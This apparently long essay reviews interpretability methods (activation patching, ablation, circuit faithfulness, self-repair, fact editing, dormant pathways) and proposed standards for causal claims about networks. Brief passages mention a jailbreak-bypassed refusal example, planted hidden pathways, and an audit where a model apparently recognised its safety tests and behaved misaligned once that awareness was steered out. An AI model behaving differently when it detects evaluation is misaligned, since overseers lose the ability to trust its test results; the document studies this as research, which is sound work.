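An attribution should credit *x*₂ if the question is what the model uses. When *x*₂ alone rises from 2 to 3, the output of *x*₁ − *x*₂ falls by 1. If the sensor for *x*₂ failed and reported zero, every prediction would contain the full disturbance. A developer who trusted a score of zero and deleted *x*₂ would make the model worse. A score of zero for carbohydrates is the right answer about diabetes, but a clinic could not tell from it that the model needs an accurate record of breakfast.

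In their 2021 paper, Wilming and colleagues accept that measures of influence can help with debugging. But they object that correlated features can't vary independently in the data, so changing one at a time reveals little about how the model behaves in normal use. *Explainable AI needs formalization* makes the stronger claim that, in an equivalent example, intervening on *x*₂ would not affect the output at all.

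That is true of only one of two interventions. Increasing the disturbance raises *x*₁ and *x*₂ together and leaves the output the same, while editing only the recorded value of *x*₂ changes the output. The first intervention is relevant to how the model responds to events in the world, and the second to how it responds to a faulty or manipulated input.

A weight alone doesn't show why the model uses a feature, even when the question is about the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes a hiring model with a nonzero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may use the attribute as evidence about job performance, or to remove the attribute's influence on another feature. In the second case, deleting the attribute could introduce the dependence that a regulator wants to prevent. In the opening example, the output *x*₁ − *x*₂ is uncorrelated with *d*, but deleting *x*₂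 leaves *x*₁, which has a correlation of 0.71 with *d*.

For a linear model, reporting both each feature's weight and the feature's covariance with the output would help distinguish these cases. A large weight with a covariance near zero suggests that the model uses the feature to cancel something. The model ignores a feature with zero weight, even if the feature's covariance with the output is large.

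## Ablation, patching and editing: how the chosen comparison changes the answer

To find out what an internal component does, researchers usually replace its output and run the network again. The result depends on what they replace the output with, which other components they hold fixed, and how they score the change.

Much of the evidence comes from one task, finishing a sentence such as "After Mary and John arrived at the park, John handed a ball to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once, and the small language model GPT-2 small nearly always gives it a higher probability than "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained this behaviour with a circuit, a subset of the model's components that supposedly produces most of it. The circuit contains 26 attention heads, which are components that move information between token positions.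 Some of these heads detect the repeated name, and others, called "name movers", copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

### Patching one head

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe activation patching as three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt. Here the second "John" becomes "Mary", so the right answer is now "John".
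3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but give one head its stored activation from the clean run.

The usual measure is the logit difference (LD), the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". It ignores any head that raises all names equally. The share of the behaviour that the patch restores is

(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is +3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and −1.5 in the patched run. Patching the head restores 1.5 of the 6-point gap, or 25%. A negative share would mean that the head's clean activation pushes the model towards the wrong name.

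Researchers can also patch in the other direction, putting a corrupted activation into the clean run. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, while corrupting it tests whether it is necessary. The same head can therefore score 100% in one direction and zero in the other. If either of two heads is enough to produce "Mary", restoring one brings the answer back in full, but corrupting one changes nothing. If the model needs both, restoring one does nothing and corrupting one destroys the answer.

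### Three ways to remove a head

Ablation needs a replacement value too. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, mean ablation uses its average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its value on another prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary, because there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a component.

The choice of comparison can change the sign of the effect. Suppose a head adds −2 to the logit difference on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one.

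| Replacement | Head's new contribution | Change in logit difference | The head appears to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | +2 | Hurt |
| Mean of the two prompts | −3 | −1 | Help |
| Value on the corrupted prompt | −4 | −2 | Help |

This head favours "John" on both prompts, but less strongly when the answer is "Mary". Zero ablation removes both this constant preference and the useful difference between the prompts, while the other two methods remove only the difference. The mean also depends on which prompts the researcher averages.

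Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the choice of ablation can change which connections count as part of a circuit. They use a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because a compiler wrote its weights. The model computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. This connection counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it intact.

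Earlier researchers had tested three circuit-finding algorithms on this model using resampling, but graded them against the circuit that zero ablation requires. None of the algorithms matched it fully. When Miller and colleagues graded them against the resampling circuit instead, and had all three work on connections, every algorithm matched it perfectly. For the name task, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation to study how the model determines that a name should come next, and mean ablation to study how it picks the right name.

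### One circuit with many scores

A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the full model's logit difference that remains when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 87% when they replaced the outputs of the other heads with averages over prompts containing three unrelated names.

Miller and colleagues varied that procedure. Ablating connections between components instead of whole components raised the score. The score fell when they used resampled values instead of means, and when they ablated at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit's specification. Some combinations of these choices scored above 100% and others below 0%, which means that the circuit on its own preferred the wrong name. Ablating specific connections at specific positions, which best matches the original hypothesis, gave a median well above 100%, so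 components outside the circuit must, on balance, reduce the model's preference for the right name.

Even the order of averaging and dividing changes a circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.05, or 98%, while averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 1,000%, gives 538%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Averaging the percentages gives substantially higher scores on their circuit, and a few prompts have scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

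The way an input is corrupted can change which components appear important. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping a name with adding random noise to its embedding. With noise, head 0.10 (head 10 in layer 0) appeared to hurt the model's performance, although earlier work had found that it helps by detecting the repeated name. The head did not appear harmful when they swapped names.

The likely cause is that noise disrupts the network instead of just removing the information under study. On clean prompts, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the right name. Under noise, the two names received similar shares, 26% and 21%. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers then recovered only 49% of the logit difference, compared with 104% after a name swap. This supports the name swap as the better comparison, although the evidence about the cause is indirect.

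The choice of metric can also hide a head's effect. Head 11.10 lowers the logit of the right name, but Zhang and Nanda missed it when they swapped names and measured probability instead of logit difference. The corrupted prompt had already reduced the right name's probability to 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. They also detected at most one of the three name movers when they corrupted the second appearance of the repeated name, but all three with almost every technique when they corrupted the two names in the opening clause.

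More recent work finds that automated methods are no more stable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in at least one of them.

An overlap of 1.0 would mean identical circuits. On a task about completing a range of years, the overlap fell to 0.086 when the 2025 paper changed how one method combined its scores across prompts and which replacement values it used. On the name task, two variants of the same method had an overlap of 0.071.

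*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that one algorithm returned different circuits when only the order in which it tested the heads within a layer changed, and that another was sensitive to which names appeared in the sentences. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents a method that reduces the variation from drawing new prompts, but finds that rephrasing the same input can still produce a substantially different circuit. If a network has several components that can do the same job, different subsets may each be enough, so little overlap between two circuits doesn't prove that either is wrong.

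### When other heads compensate

Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which the model converts into logits at the end. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the right answer's logit. Its total effect also includes how later components, called mediators, respond to that output.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the change in the logit after ablation minus the change in the head's direct effect. In its example, a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so later components make up the other 0.3. The other rows below vary how later components respond.

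| Head's direct effect | Response of later components | Change in logit after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| +0.5 | +0.7 | +0.2 |

In the last row, the head pushes towards the right answer, but removing it improves the output. An analyst who relied on ablation would call the head harmful.

Measured averages usually resemble the middle row. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. At middle layers, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. On average, the compensation was smaller than the direct effect at every layer past layer 13, so it reduced the total effect without changing its sign.

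Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text. In some cases the effect reversed and the model did better without the head, because compensation exceeded the head's original direct effect. The amount of compensation for the same head varied greatly from token to token.

Part of this repair comes from rescaling. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head often shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the right answer's logit is 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and ablation enlarges the remainder by 5%. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.05 ≈ 15.2, higher than before, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda observed such increases under zero ablation in a last-layer head, where only this rescaling could have caused them.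 They estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but describe the figure as a rough indication.

Other repair comes from particular heads. In the name task, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that one backup head's direct contribution rose from +0.07 to +0.21 after the main name movers were removed, while a randomly chosen head's stayed near zero. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to two heads that normally suppress the right name. When the name movers are removed, these heads attend less to that name and so suppress it less.

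Someone who plans to delete a head needs the total effect. The direct effect is more informative about what the head contributes in the intact network, though it misses anything the head does by supplying information to later components. Ablating the suspected backups along with the head helps distinguish a head that does nothing from one that has a substitute.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

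Editing a network's weights raises a similar problem. Causal tracing looks for the layers that carry a fact, such as Paris being in France. The researcher adds noise to the embedding of "Paris", restores the clean activations at a few adjacent layers, and measures how much the probability of "France" recovers. ROME is a method that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one layer, and its developers used averaged tracing results to choose that layer.

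Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing predicts where editing works, using 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew. At layer 6, ROME's default, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was near zero. They then predicted edit success across nine layers:

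| Predictor | Variance in edit success explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Edited layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, tracing explains only another 0.1 percentage points of the variance, partly because so little is left to explain. Layer alone explains 94.7%, and much of that probably comes from the contrast between the last layer and the others, where ROME's average success score was above 96%. Still, tracing explained only about 2% of the remaining variance.

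The follow-up experiments are less vulnerable to this problem. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on several tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject, the same input that tracing uses.

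The layer-6 correlation is measured across different facts at one layer, but a developer who wants to change one fact has to compare layers for that fact. In practice this difference hardly matters for ROME, because always editing layer 6 gave an average success score of 99%.

These results are strong evidence against using tracing to choose a layer for these editing methods, but they don't show that tracing is wrong about where the network carries the fact. Restoring an activation tests whether the information there is enough to bring back an answer, while an edit tests whether new weights can override the answer, which may be possible at many layers. Hase and colleagues draw the same distinction and warn that a successful edit may therefore not show where a fact is stored.

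### A patch that works through a dormant pathway

A component can carry many features, so patching all of it may be too coarse. Researchers therefore also patch a single direction, replacing only the activation's value along it. Distributed alignment search trains the direction so that the patch produces the desired answer.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can mislead with a network that copies a number *x*. Its three hidden units hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second and 1 times the third. The first unit is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, since it could affect the output but is always zero. The output therefore comes entirely from the third unit.

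Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along a direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input were 5. The patch does this without changing the third unit, the only one that normally carries the input to the output. Instead, variation in the disconnected first unit activates the dormant second unit, which changes the output.

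Makelov and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for a direction encoding which name comes first. They looked in the residual stream and in an MLP, a part of each layer that processes one token position at a time. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| What the patch replaced | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
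|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| One trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The part of that direction that later steps use | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |

The sign in the MLP column depends on how much the researcher patches. Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the right answer, while replacing one direction within it moves the model almost halfway to a tie. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminates most of the effect, as the toy network would suggest. Removing the disconnected part of the residual-stream direction barely changes its effect, and Makelov and colleagues present that direction as a success for the method.

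They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. Random weights contain no learned mechanism for tracking names, so this is good evidence that a successful patch doesn't by itself identify a mechanism the model uses.

The same mathematics may explain the editing results. A ROME edit is approximately equivalent to intervening on one direction, and when Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention lost almost all of its effect. An edit could therefore succeed in a layer that never stored the fact.

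### What the reply establishes

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that testing a direction by removing its disconnected part would also reject a good one. In the toy network, patching the third unit alone correctly changes the output from 1 to 5. The part of that direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching with it raises the output only to 1.8, a fifth of the intended change.

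That result depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a direction of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length makes the output 5 again. (Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but the calculation gives the opposite.) Rescaling also restores the full effect of the misleading direction, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in the toy network. The toy network outputs a single number, so only one direction affects the output, and patching along it always replaces the output completely. GPT-2's MLP writes 768 numbers, so the test can separate good directions from bad ones there.

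Their objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP patch changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that a percentage reduction can look large when the model was nearly undecided to begin with, but here the model's average logit difference was 3.5, which corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1. A 46.7% reduction would bring those odds down to roughly 6 to 1, a real change even though the top answer stays the same.

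Wu and colleagues also point out that each direction in the fact experiment came from a single pair of facts. Such a direction may just make the model return the other fact's answer, and would probably not work on new facts. This weakens the fact experiment but not the name experiment, because the test sentences there used new names and templates.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues regard the pathway as a real property of the network that a good method should find. That is reasonable if the question is what an intervention can make the network do, but the MLP patch gives the wrong answer about how the network normally completes the sentence. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call the missing assumption "pathway exclusivity", meaning that patching doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits.

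### How often patches use hidden pathways

Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention produce activations unlike any that occur naturally, and gives synthetic examples in which such activations trigger hidden pathways. Neither result shows how often these problems occur in practice.

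Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made the question testable by planting pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models' normal answers did not change. Switching the pathways off showed which patches relied on them. In a task that required choosing "he" or "she", distributed alignment search readily found the planted pathways. Where the pathways produced unusual activity in individual units, 81% to 100% of the successful patches worked mainly through the pathways.

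Distrusting patches that move an activation far from its natural values was not a reliable way to catch misleading ones on the pronoun task. Two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying successes that relied on a planted pathway, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, because these misleading patches tended to be closer to natural activations than the sound ones.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on units outside their natural range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a subject–verb agreement task, but only when Liu and Chen excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal from the search. They call these cases candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model.

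The low figure for GPT-2 doesn't refute Makelov and colleagues. Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, where the earlier study had also found a sound direction, rather than the hidden activations of an MLP. Liu and Chen's check can also miss a pathway whose units each stay within their usual range but are unusual in combination.

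## Proposed standards for causal claims about networks

The dispute over dormant pathways was mostly about what researchers can justifiably claim from a successful patch. Several groups have proposed rules for matching claims to evidence, which would at least clarify what people disagree about in disputes like this one.

### Three kinds of causal question

Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's causal ladder, which ranks questions by the evidence needed to answer them. Their running example is a model that refuses harmful requests unless a user finds a jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses its training.

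| Rung | Question | A positive result supports | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | Do activations at this layer predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Interventional | Does replacing these activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
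| Counterfactual | On this jailbroken prompt, which change would have produced a refusal? | That change would have worked on this run | Whether it would work on other prompts |

Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues also want researchers to name the estimand, the interventions they allow, and the equivalence class (the set of explanations the evidence cannot tell apart). If every honest answer in a dataset is also formal, "honesty direction" and "formality direction" belong to the same class, and researchers who report only the first have chosen between them without evidence.

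Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable, but this is less true of networks than of patients, who cannot both take a drug and go without it. A researcher can fix the prompt and the random seed, change one activation, and run the model again. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to test. To test whether the model would have refused "if it had recognised the harm", a researcher would need to know which change in the activations amounts to recognising harm.

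One study measured how often papers claim more than their evidence supports. It placed 186 claims from 50 papers on the causal ladder, giving each claim one rung for its method and another for its language. The language was on a higher rung than the method in 53.5% of cases. A language model did the main coding with some human checking, and the rate was only 41.9% when the same model repeated the task with a fixed prompt.

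The percentage also depends on what a few verbs mean. The coding rules place "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, so a probing paper that uses the word has the largest possible gap. But Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors places "X encodes Y" on the observational rung, where the same paper would have no gap. They say the percentage measures ambiguous wording, not unreliable findings. Naming the estimand seems more useful than restricting the verb, because a reader who knows exactly what a study measured is less likely to be misled by "encodes".

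### Disclosing the assumptions

Lin and Liu propose a rule for any paper that makes a causal claim about a network. The paper should:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. Name the strategy that identifies the causal effect.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, give a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a finding that would count against it.
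5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions failed.

They borrow the practice from econometrics, where it has not ended disputes about causes but has given critics something specific to dispute. Their main complaint is that interpretability papers offer a validation score in place of an assumption:

| Method | Score usually reported | Assumption the score does not test |
|---|---|---|
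| Activation patching | Change in logit difference | The patch does not work through a dormant pathway |
| Steering with a sparse-autoencoder feature | Change in behaviour | The feature is a basic unit of the network and not an arbitrary mixture |
| Probing, then ablation | Drop in performance | The ablation removed the whole concept |

There is already evidence against the second assumption. Lin and Liu cite work by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger sparse autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

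Lin and Liu audited ten papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five used a validation score as causal support without stating the assumptions separately, and three did so in part. The other two did not do this, and both were mainly critiques of existing methods. One person did the coding and the papers were hand-picked, so the audit shows that the problem occurs in prominent work but not how common it is.

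An extension to 30 papers adds little. Two people coded each paper from its title, abstract and publication details, and neither found a dedicated section in any of them. Lin and Liu treat this as their most robust result, but the count had to be zero because an abstract cannot contain such a section.

The coders also disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all. They gave the same code to 57% of papers. Given how often each coder used each code, chance alone would have produced about 42%. Cohen's kappa measures the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

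κ = (0.57 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) = 0.26

A later re-coding agreed even less with the settled codes (κ = 0.08). Lin and Liu argue that this strengthens their case, because clear disclosures would be easy to code. Vague papers would produce low agreement, but so would a vague coding rule or a lack of access to the full text. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

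Disclosing an assumption also does not establish that it is true. With disclosure, readers of the first paper on the name-completion circuit would have known that the result relied on patches not activating other pathways, but somebody would still have had to test whether they did.

### Random networks as a null comparison

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes checking an interpretability method by applying the whole method to a network with random weights, which cannot have learned anything. The check resembles a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested thousands of locations without correcting for the number of tests.

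The procedure is to score the trained network, then repeat the analysis on *B* random networks with the same architecture. The p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty are enough to get below 0.05.

| Probe | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
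|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | Every layer much better | No layer distinguishable |
| Part of speech, BERT | Better | Only the middle layers better |

Random networks do well on these tasks because they still give different words different vectors. A probe can learn that the vector for "awful" usually means a bad review, whatever the layers do. The sentiment result therefore shows that this probe's accuracy is not evidence that training put information about sentiment in BERT's layers, though the layers may still contain it.

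A third experiment tested whether the small model Pythia-160m represents where places are. The random networks kept the trained word embeddings, and only the layers above them were randomised. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude, and this fell to about 38% by the end of the random layers. Trained layers did slightly better than random ones, with a Z-score of about 25 in the final layers. The Z-score is large partly because the random networks differ so little from one another, so it is strong evidence that a difference exists but doesn't show that the difference is large.

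Different null comparisons test different claims, and some are useless for a given method. The paper also suggests randomly rotating the activations. This can test a claim about individual neurons, but it leaves the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe unchanged, because the probe's weights can rotate to match.

Comparing a trained network with a random one does not rule out confounding. The trained network may well represent a benchmark's format better, so Sahoo and colleagues' reasoning probe could pass this test without supporting the claim about reasoning.

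### Repeating the analysis on resampled prompts

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* recommends measuring how much a circuit depends on the particular prompts used to find it. The researcher draws 100 new datasets from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and searches for a circuit using each. The researcher then computes the overlap between pairs of circuits, with the same score the paper used to compare circuit-finding methods, and averages the results.

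| How the data varied | Average overlap | Prompts on which the circuit and the full model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| Generating new prompts | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their connections. The paper tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable if its overlap under resampling is above 0.8, which means sharing more than about 89% of connections.

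Resampling changed the circuits more than new prompts did, which is odd because the two figures should be similar if the datasets were equally large. Resampled datasets contain duplicates, which may affect which connections a method includes. The 0.8 threshold could therefore be stricter than it looks.

Some of the variation is real. When the paper computed each connection's effect exactly instead of approximating it, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. A circuit may be unstable because there were too few prompts, the approximation was poor, or several circuits work equally well, and resampling doesn't show which of these is the cause.

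A result can be stable under resampling and still be wrong, because resampling preserves whatever confounding the original prompts contained. The probe that detected benchmarks would probably have yielded nearly the same direction in every resample.

### Checking results while an experiment runs

Researchers often look at results as they arrive and stop when the evidence seems strong enough. This invalidates an ordinary 95% confidence interval, which is designed for one look at a sample whose size was chosen in advance. With enough looks, the interval will almost certainly miss the true value at some point.

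Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. The estimand is the average of a score between 0 and 1, over a declared set of inputs and interventions. The simple version spreads the permitted error *δ* over all possible stopping points. After *n* runs, it allows an error of

*δ*<sub>n</sub> = 6*δ* / (π²*n*²)

and reports the average plus or minus √(ln(2/*δ*<sub>n</sub>) / 2*n*). The allowances add up to *δ* even if the experiment never ends. With *δ* = 0.05 and 2,000 runs, the margin is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a single planned look using the same kind of bound.

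A second version is much tighter when the scores vary little. For each possible average *m*, it tracks an imaginary gambler who bets on whether the next score will be above or below *m*. If *m* is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%. The method rules out every *m* for which the gambler's money has grown twentyfold.

Asiaee tested both versions on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. The score was the share of the logit difference that patching the circuit restored.

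| Circuit | Average recovery | Runs to establish at least 90%, simple version | Runs, betting version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 0.964 | More than 2,000 | 110 |
| 13 heads | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 |

Both circuits pass, so the test cannot determine which is the mechanism. Asiaee states explicitly that the method solves the problem of estimation but not identification.

The score can also hide sign reversals, because Asiaee sets any recovery below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. If a patch fully restored the behaviour on 70% of prompts and pushed it equally far the wrong way on the other 30%, the true average would be 0.4, but the reported average would be 0.7. This can't have happened on a large scale here, since an average of 0.972 means that at most about 3% of prompts scored zero. In other experiments, limiting recovery to between −1 and 1 would be safer.

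The declared interventions matter as much as the statistics. Asiaee tested whether simplified versions of an image classifier still matched the original when values from one image replaced those from another. One version matched 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Researchers may sample suspected failures more often if they reweight the results to match the declared mix of interventions. If they scan all 144 heads in GPT-2 small for the best one, they should divide *δ* by 144.

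### Whether intervention makes the assumptions unnecessary

Interpretability researchers can change any activation at will, so it is unclear why they need rules designed for economists and doctors, who can't intervene so freely. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) supports this objection. Correlations strongly suggested that response length confounded a score meant to show which attention heads produce social bias, but an intervention ruled length out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then confirm by intervention or other methods. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that even the encoding probe, which controls for several correlated properties at once, is observational.

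Intervention establishes what happened in the runs that were tried, but that may not be enough to identify a single circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. An input *X* is 0 or 1, two units *A* and *B* each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting either unit to zero while keeping the other always gives the right output, and so does keeping both. Ablation therefore supports three circuits equally well, and preferring the smallest still leaves a tie between *A* and *B*.

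A different intervention distinguishes between the explanations. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets *A* to 1, the output becomes 1, which a circuit containing only *B* cannot explain. Only the circuit with both units predicts every result. But in this example the researcher already knew which units to test. In a large network with many partial backups, finding such interventions takes most of the effort.

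### Useful tools without a causal account

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should judge their methods by success on measurable tasks connected to a real goal, rather than by how completely they explain a network. Their main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misalignment in the company's existing tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They were able to discover that the tests were unreliable without fully explaining the network.

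That seems right, but the interpretation of the 8% is still causal. It assumes that subtracting the vector removed the model's suspicion without otherwise making it behave worse. Comparing the vector with others of the same size helps check this and is much easier than reverse-engineering the model.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task matters only if it extends beyond that task. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders, which failed when the data changed. Nanda and colleagues found the same failure by testing on new data. Both groups recommend held-out tests, and the causal account adds a way to choose which conditions to hold out.

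The proposed standards do not cover all research. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, and Lin and Liu exempt papers that make no causal claim.

### Assumptions that nobody can test

Some assumptions cannot be tested, such as the assumption that there are no unknown confounders. For these, Lin and Liu accept a statement of how the conclusion would change if the assumption failed. The omitted-variable formula provides one. Suppose reward rises by 0.3 points for each unit of some feature. A hidden variable could reverse the sign only if *γδ* exceeded 0.3. If the hidden variable rises by 0.5 for each unit of the feature, each unit of the hidden variable would have to add more than 0.6 points of reward. Readers can then judge whether any plausible variable is that strong.

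Lin and Liu also expect authors to paste in standard paragraphs. They suggest that reviewers look for assumptions specific enough to be wrong. This would help, but the quality of the disclosure would still depend on the reviewers.

### Controls that create the problem

A control can produce a reversal as easily as remove one. In *Simpson's Paradox, or Why Statistics is Scary*, Jiahai Feng shows that some choice of control variable will reverse any regression coefficient. Start with

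*y = βx + γz*

and replace *z* with *z′ = z + (2β/γ)x*. Substituting gives

*y = −βx + γz′*

The predictions are identical, but the coefficient of *x* has the opposite sign. In the six-point example of chatbot responses, *β* was 1 and *γ* was −9, so controlling for *z* − (2/9)*x* instead of *z* changes the effect of length from +1 to −1.

A randomised intervention removes confounding even by variables that nobody has measured, so Feng goes too far in concluding that any study is invalid unless it investigates every possible confounder. The algebra does show that a regression's fit cannot justify its choice of controls. That justification has to come from a causal diagram, and Pearl's criterion would exclude *z′* as a control if changing *x* changes *z′*.

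It is also a mistake to remove a variable's influence from a model's predictions instead of including the variable in the model. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that predictions can be uncorrelated with an omitted variable and still be biased. For the six points, the pooled slope was −0.63. Subtracting each group's average prediction makes the predictions uncorrelated with the group, but within each group they still fall by 0.63 for every extra hundred words, while the true scores rise by 1.

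### A procedure for one claim

Suppose a researcher subtracts a model's average activations on dishonest answers from its average activations on honest ones and uses the difference as a steering vector. Adding the vector raises the share of honest answers from 50% to 60%, and the researcher concludes that the direction "causes honesty". Under the proposals above, the researcher would take the following steps.

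1. **State the estimand.** Here it is the average change in the share of honest answers when the researcher adds the vector at one layer, at a fixed strength, compared with no steering. An answer counts as honest if it matches what the model says when it has no reason to lie. Whether the model normally uses the direction is a separate question, which requires removing it.
2. **Draw the causal diagram.** The researcher decides when to steer, so nothing confounds steering with honesty. But the honest training answers were also more formal, so the vector may work by changing style. The formality of the steered answers is then a mediator, and discarding the informal ones would not be a fair control.
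3. **Separate the labels.** The researcher writes honest and dishonest answers in both formal and informal styles, then computes a balanced honesty vector and a formality vector.
4. **Fix the comparisons in advance.** These include the formality vector and several random vectors, all scaled to the same length. If the researcher also claims that a probe can read honesty, the probe needs a random-network comparison and, as Braun recommends, the best classifier built from the surface text.
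5. **Test within groups.** Some prompts tempt the model to flatter the user, and others tell it to conceal a fault. The researcher reports each kind separately, along with the share of prompts on which steering backfires.
6. **Test on a held-out condition.** A sales role-play, which played no part in building the vectors or choosing their strength, serves here.
7. **Measure the uncertainty.** The researcher resamples the training examples, uses intervals that allow for repeated checking, and divides the permitted error by the number of comparisons.
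8. **Word the claim to match the evidence**, and list the explanations that remain.

Here are some invented results, with enough prompts of each kind that chance explains little of the differences:

| Honest answers | No steering | Original vector | Formality vector | Balanced vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 40% | 70% | 68% | 47% |
| Concealment | 60% | 50% | 50% | 66% |
| Average of these two | 50% | 60% | 59% | 56.5% |
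| Sales role-play, held out | 55% | 49% | 48% | 60% |

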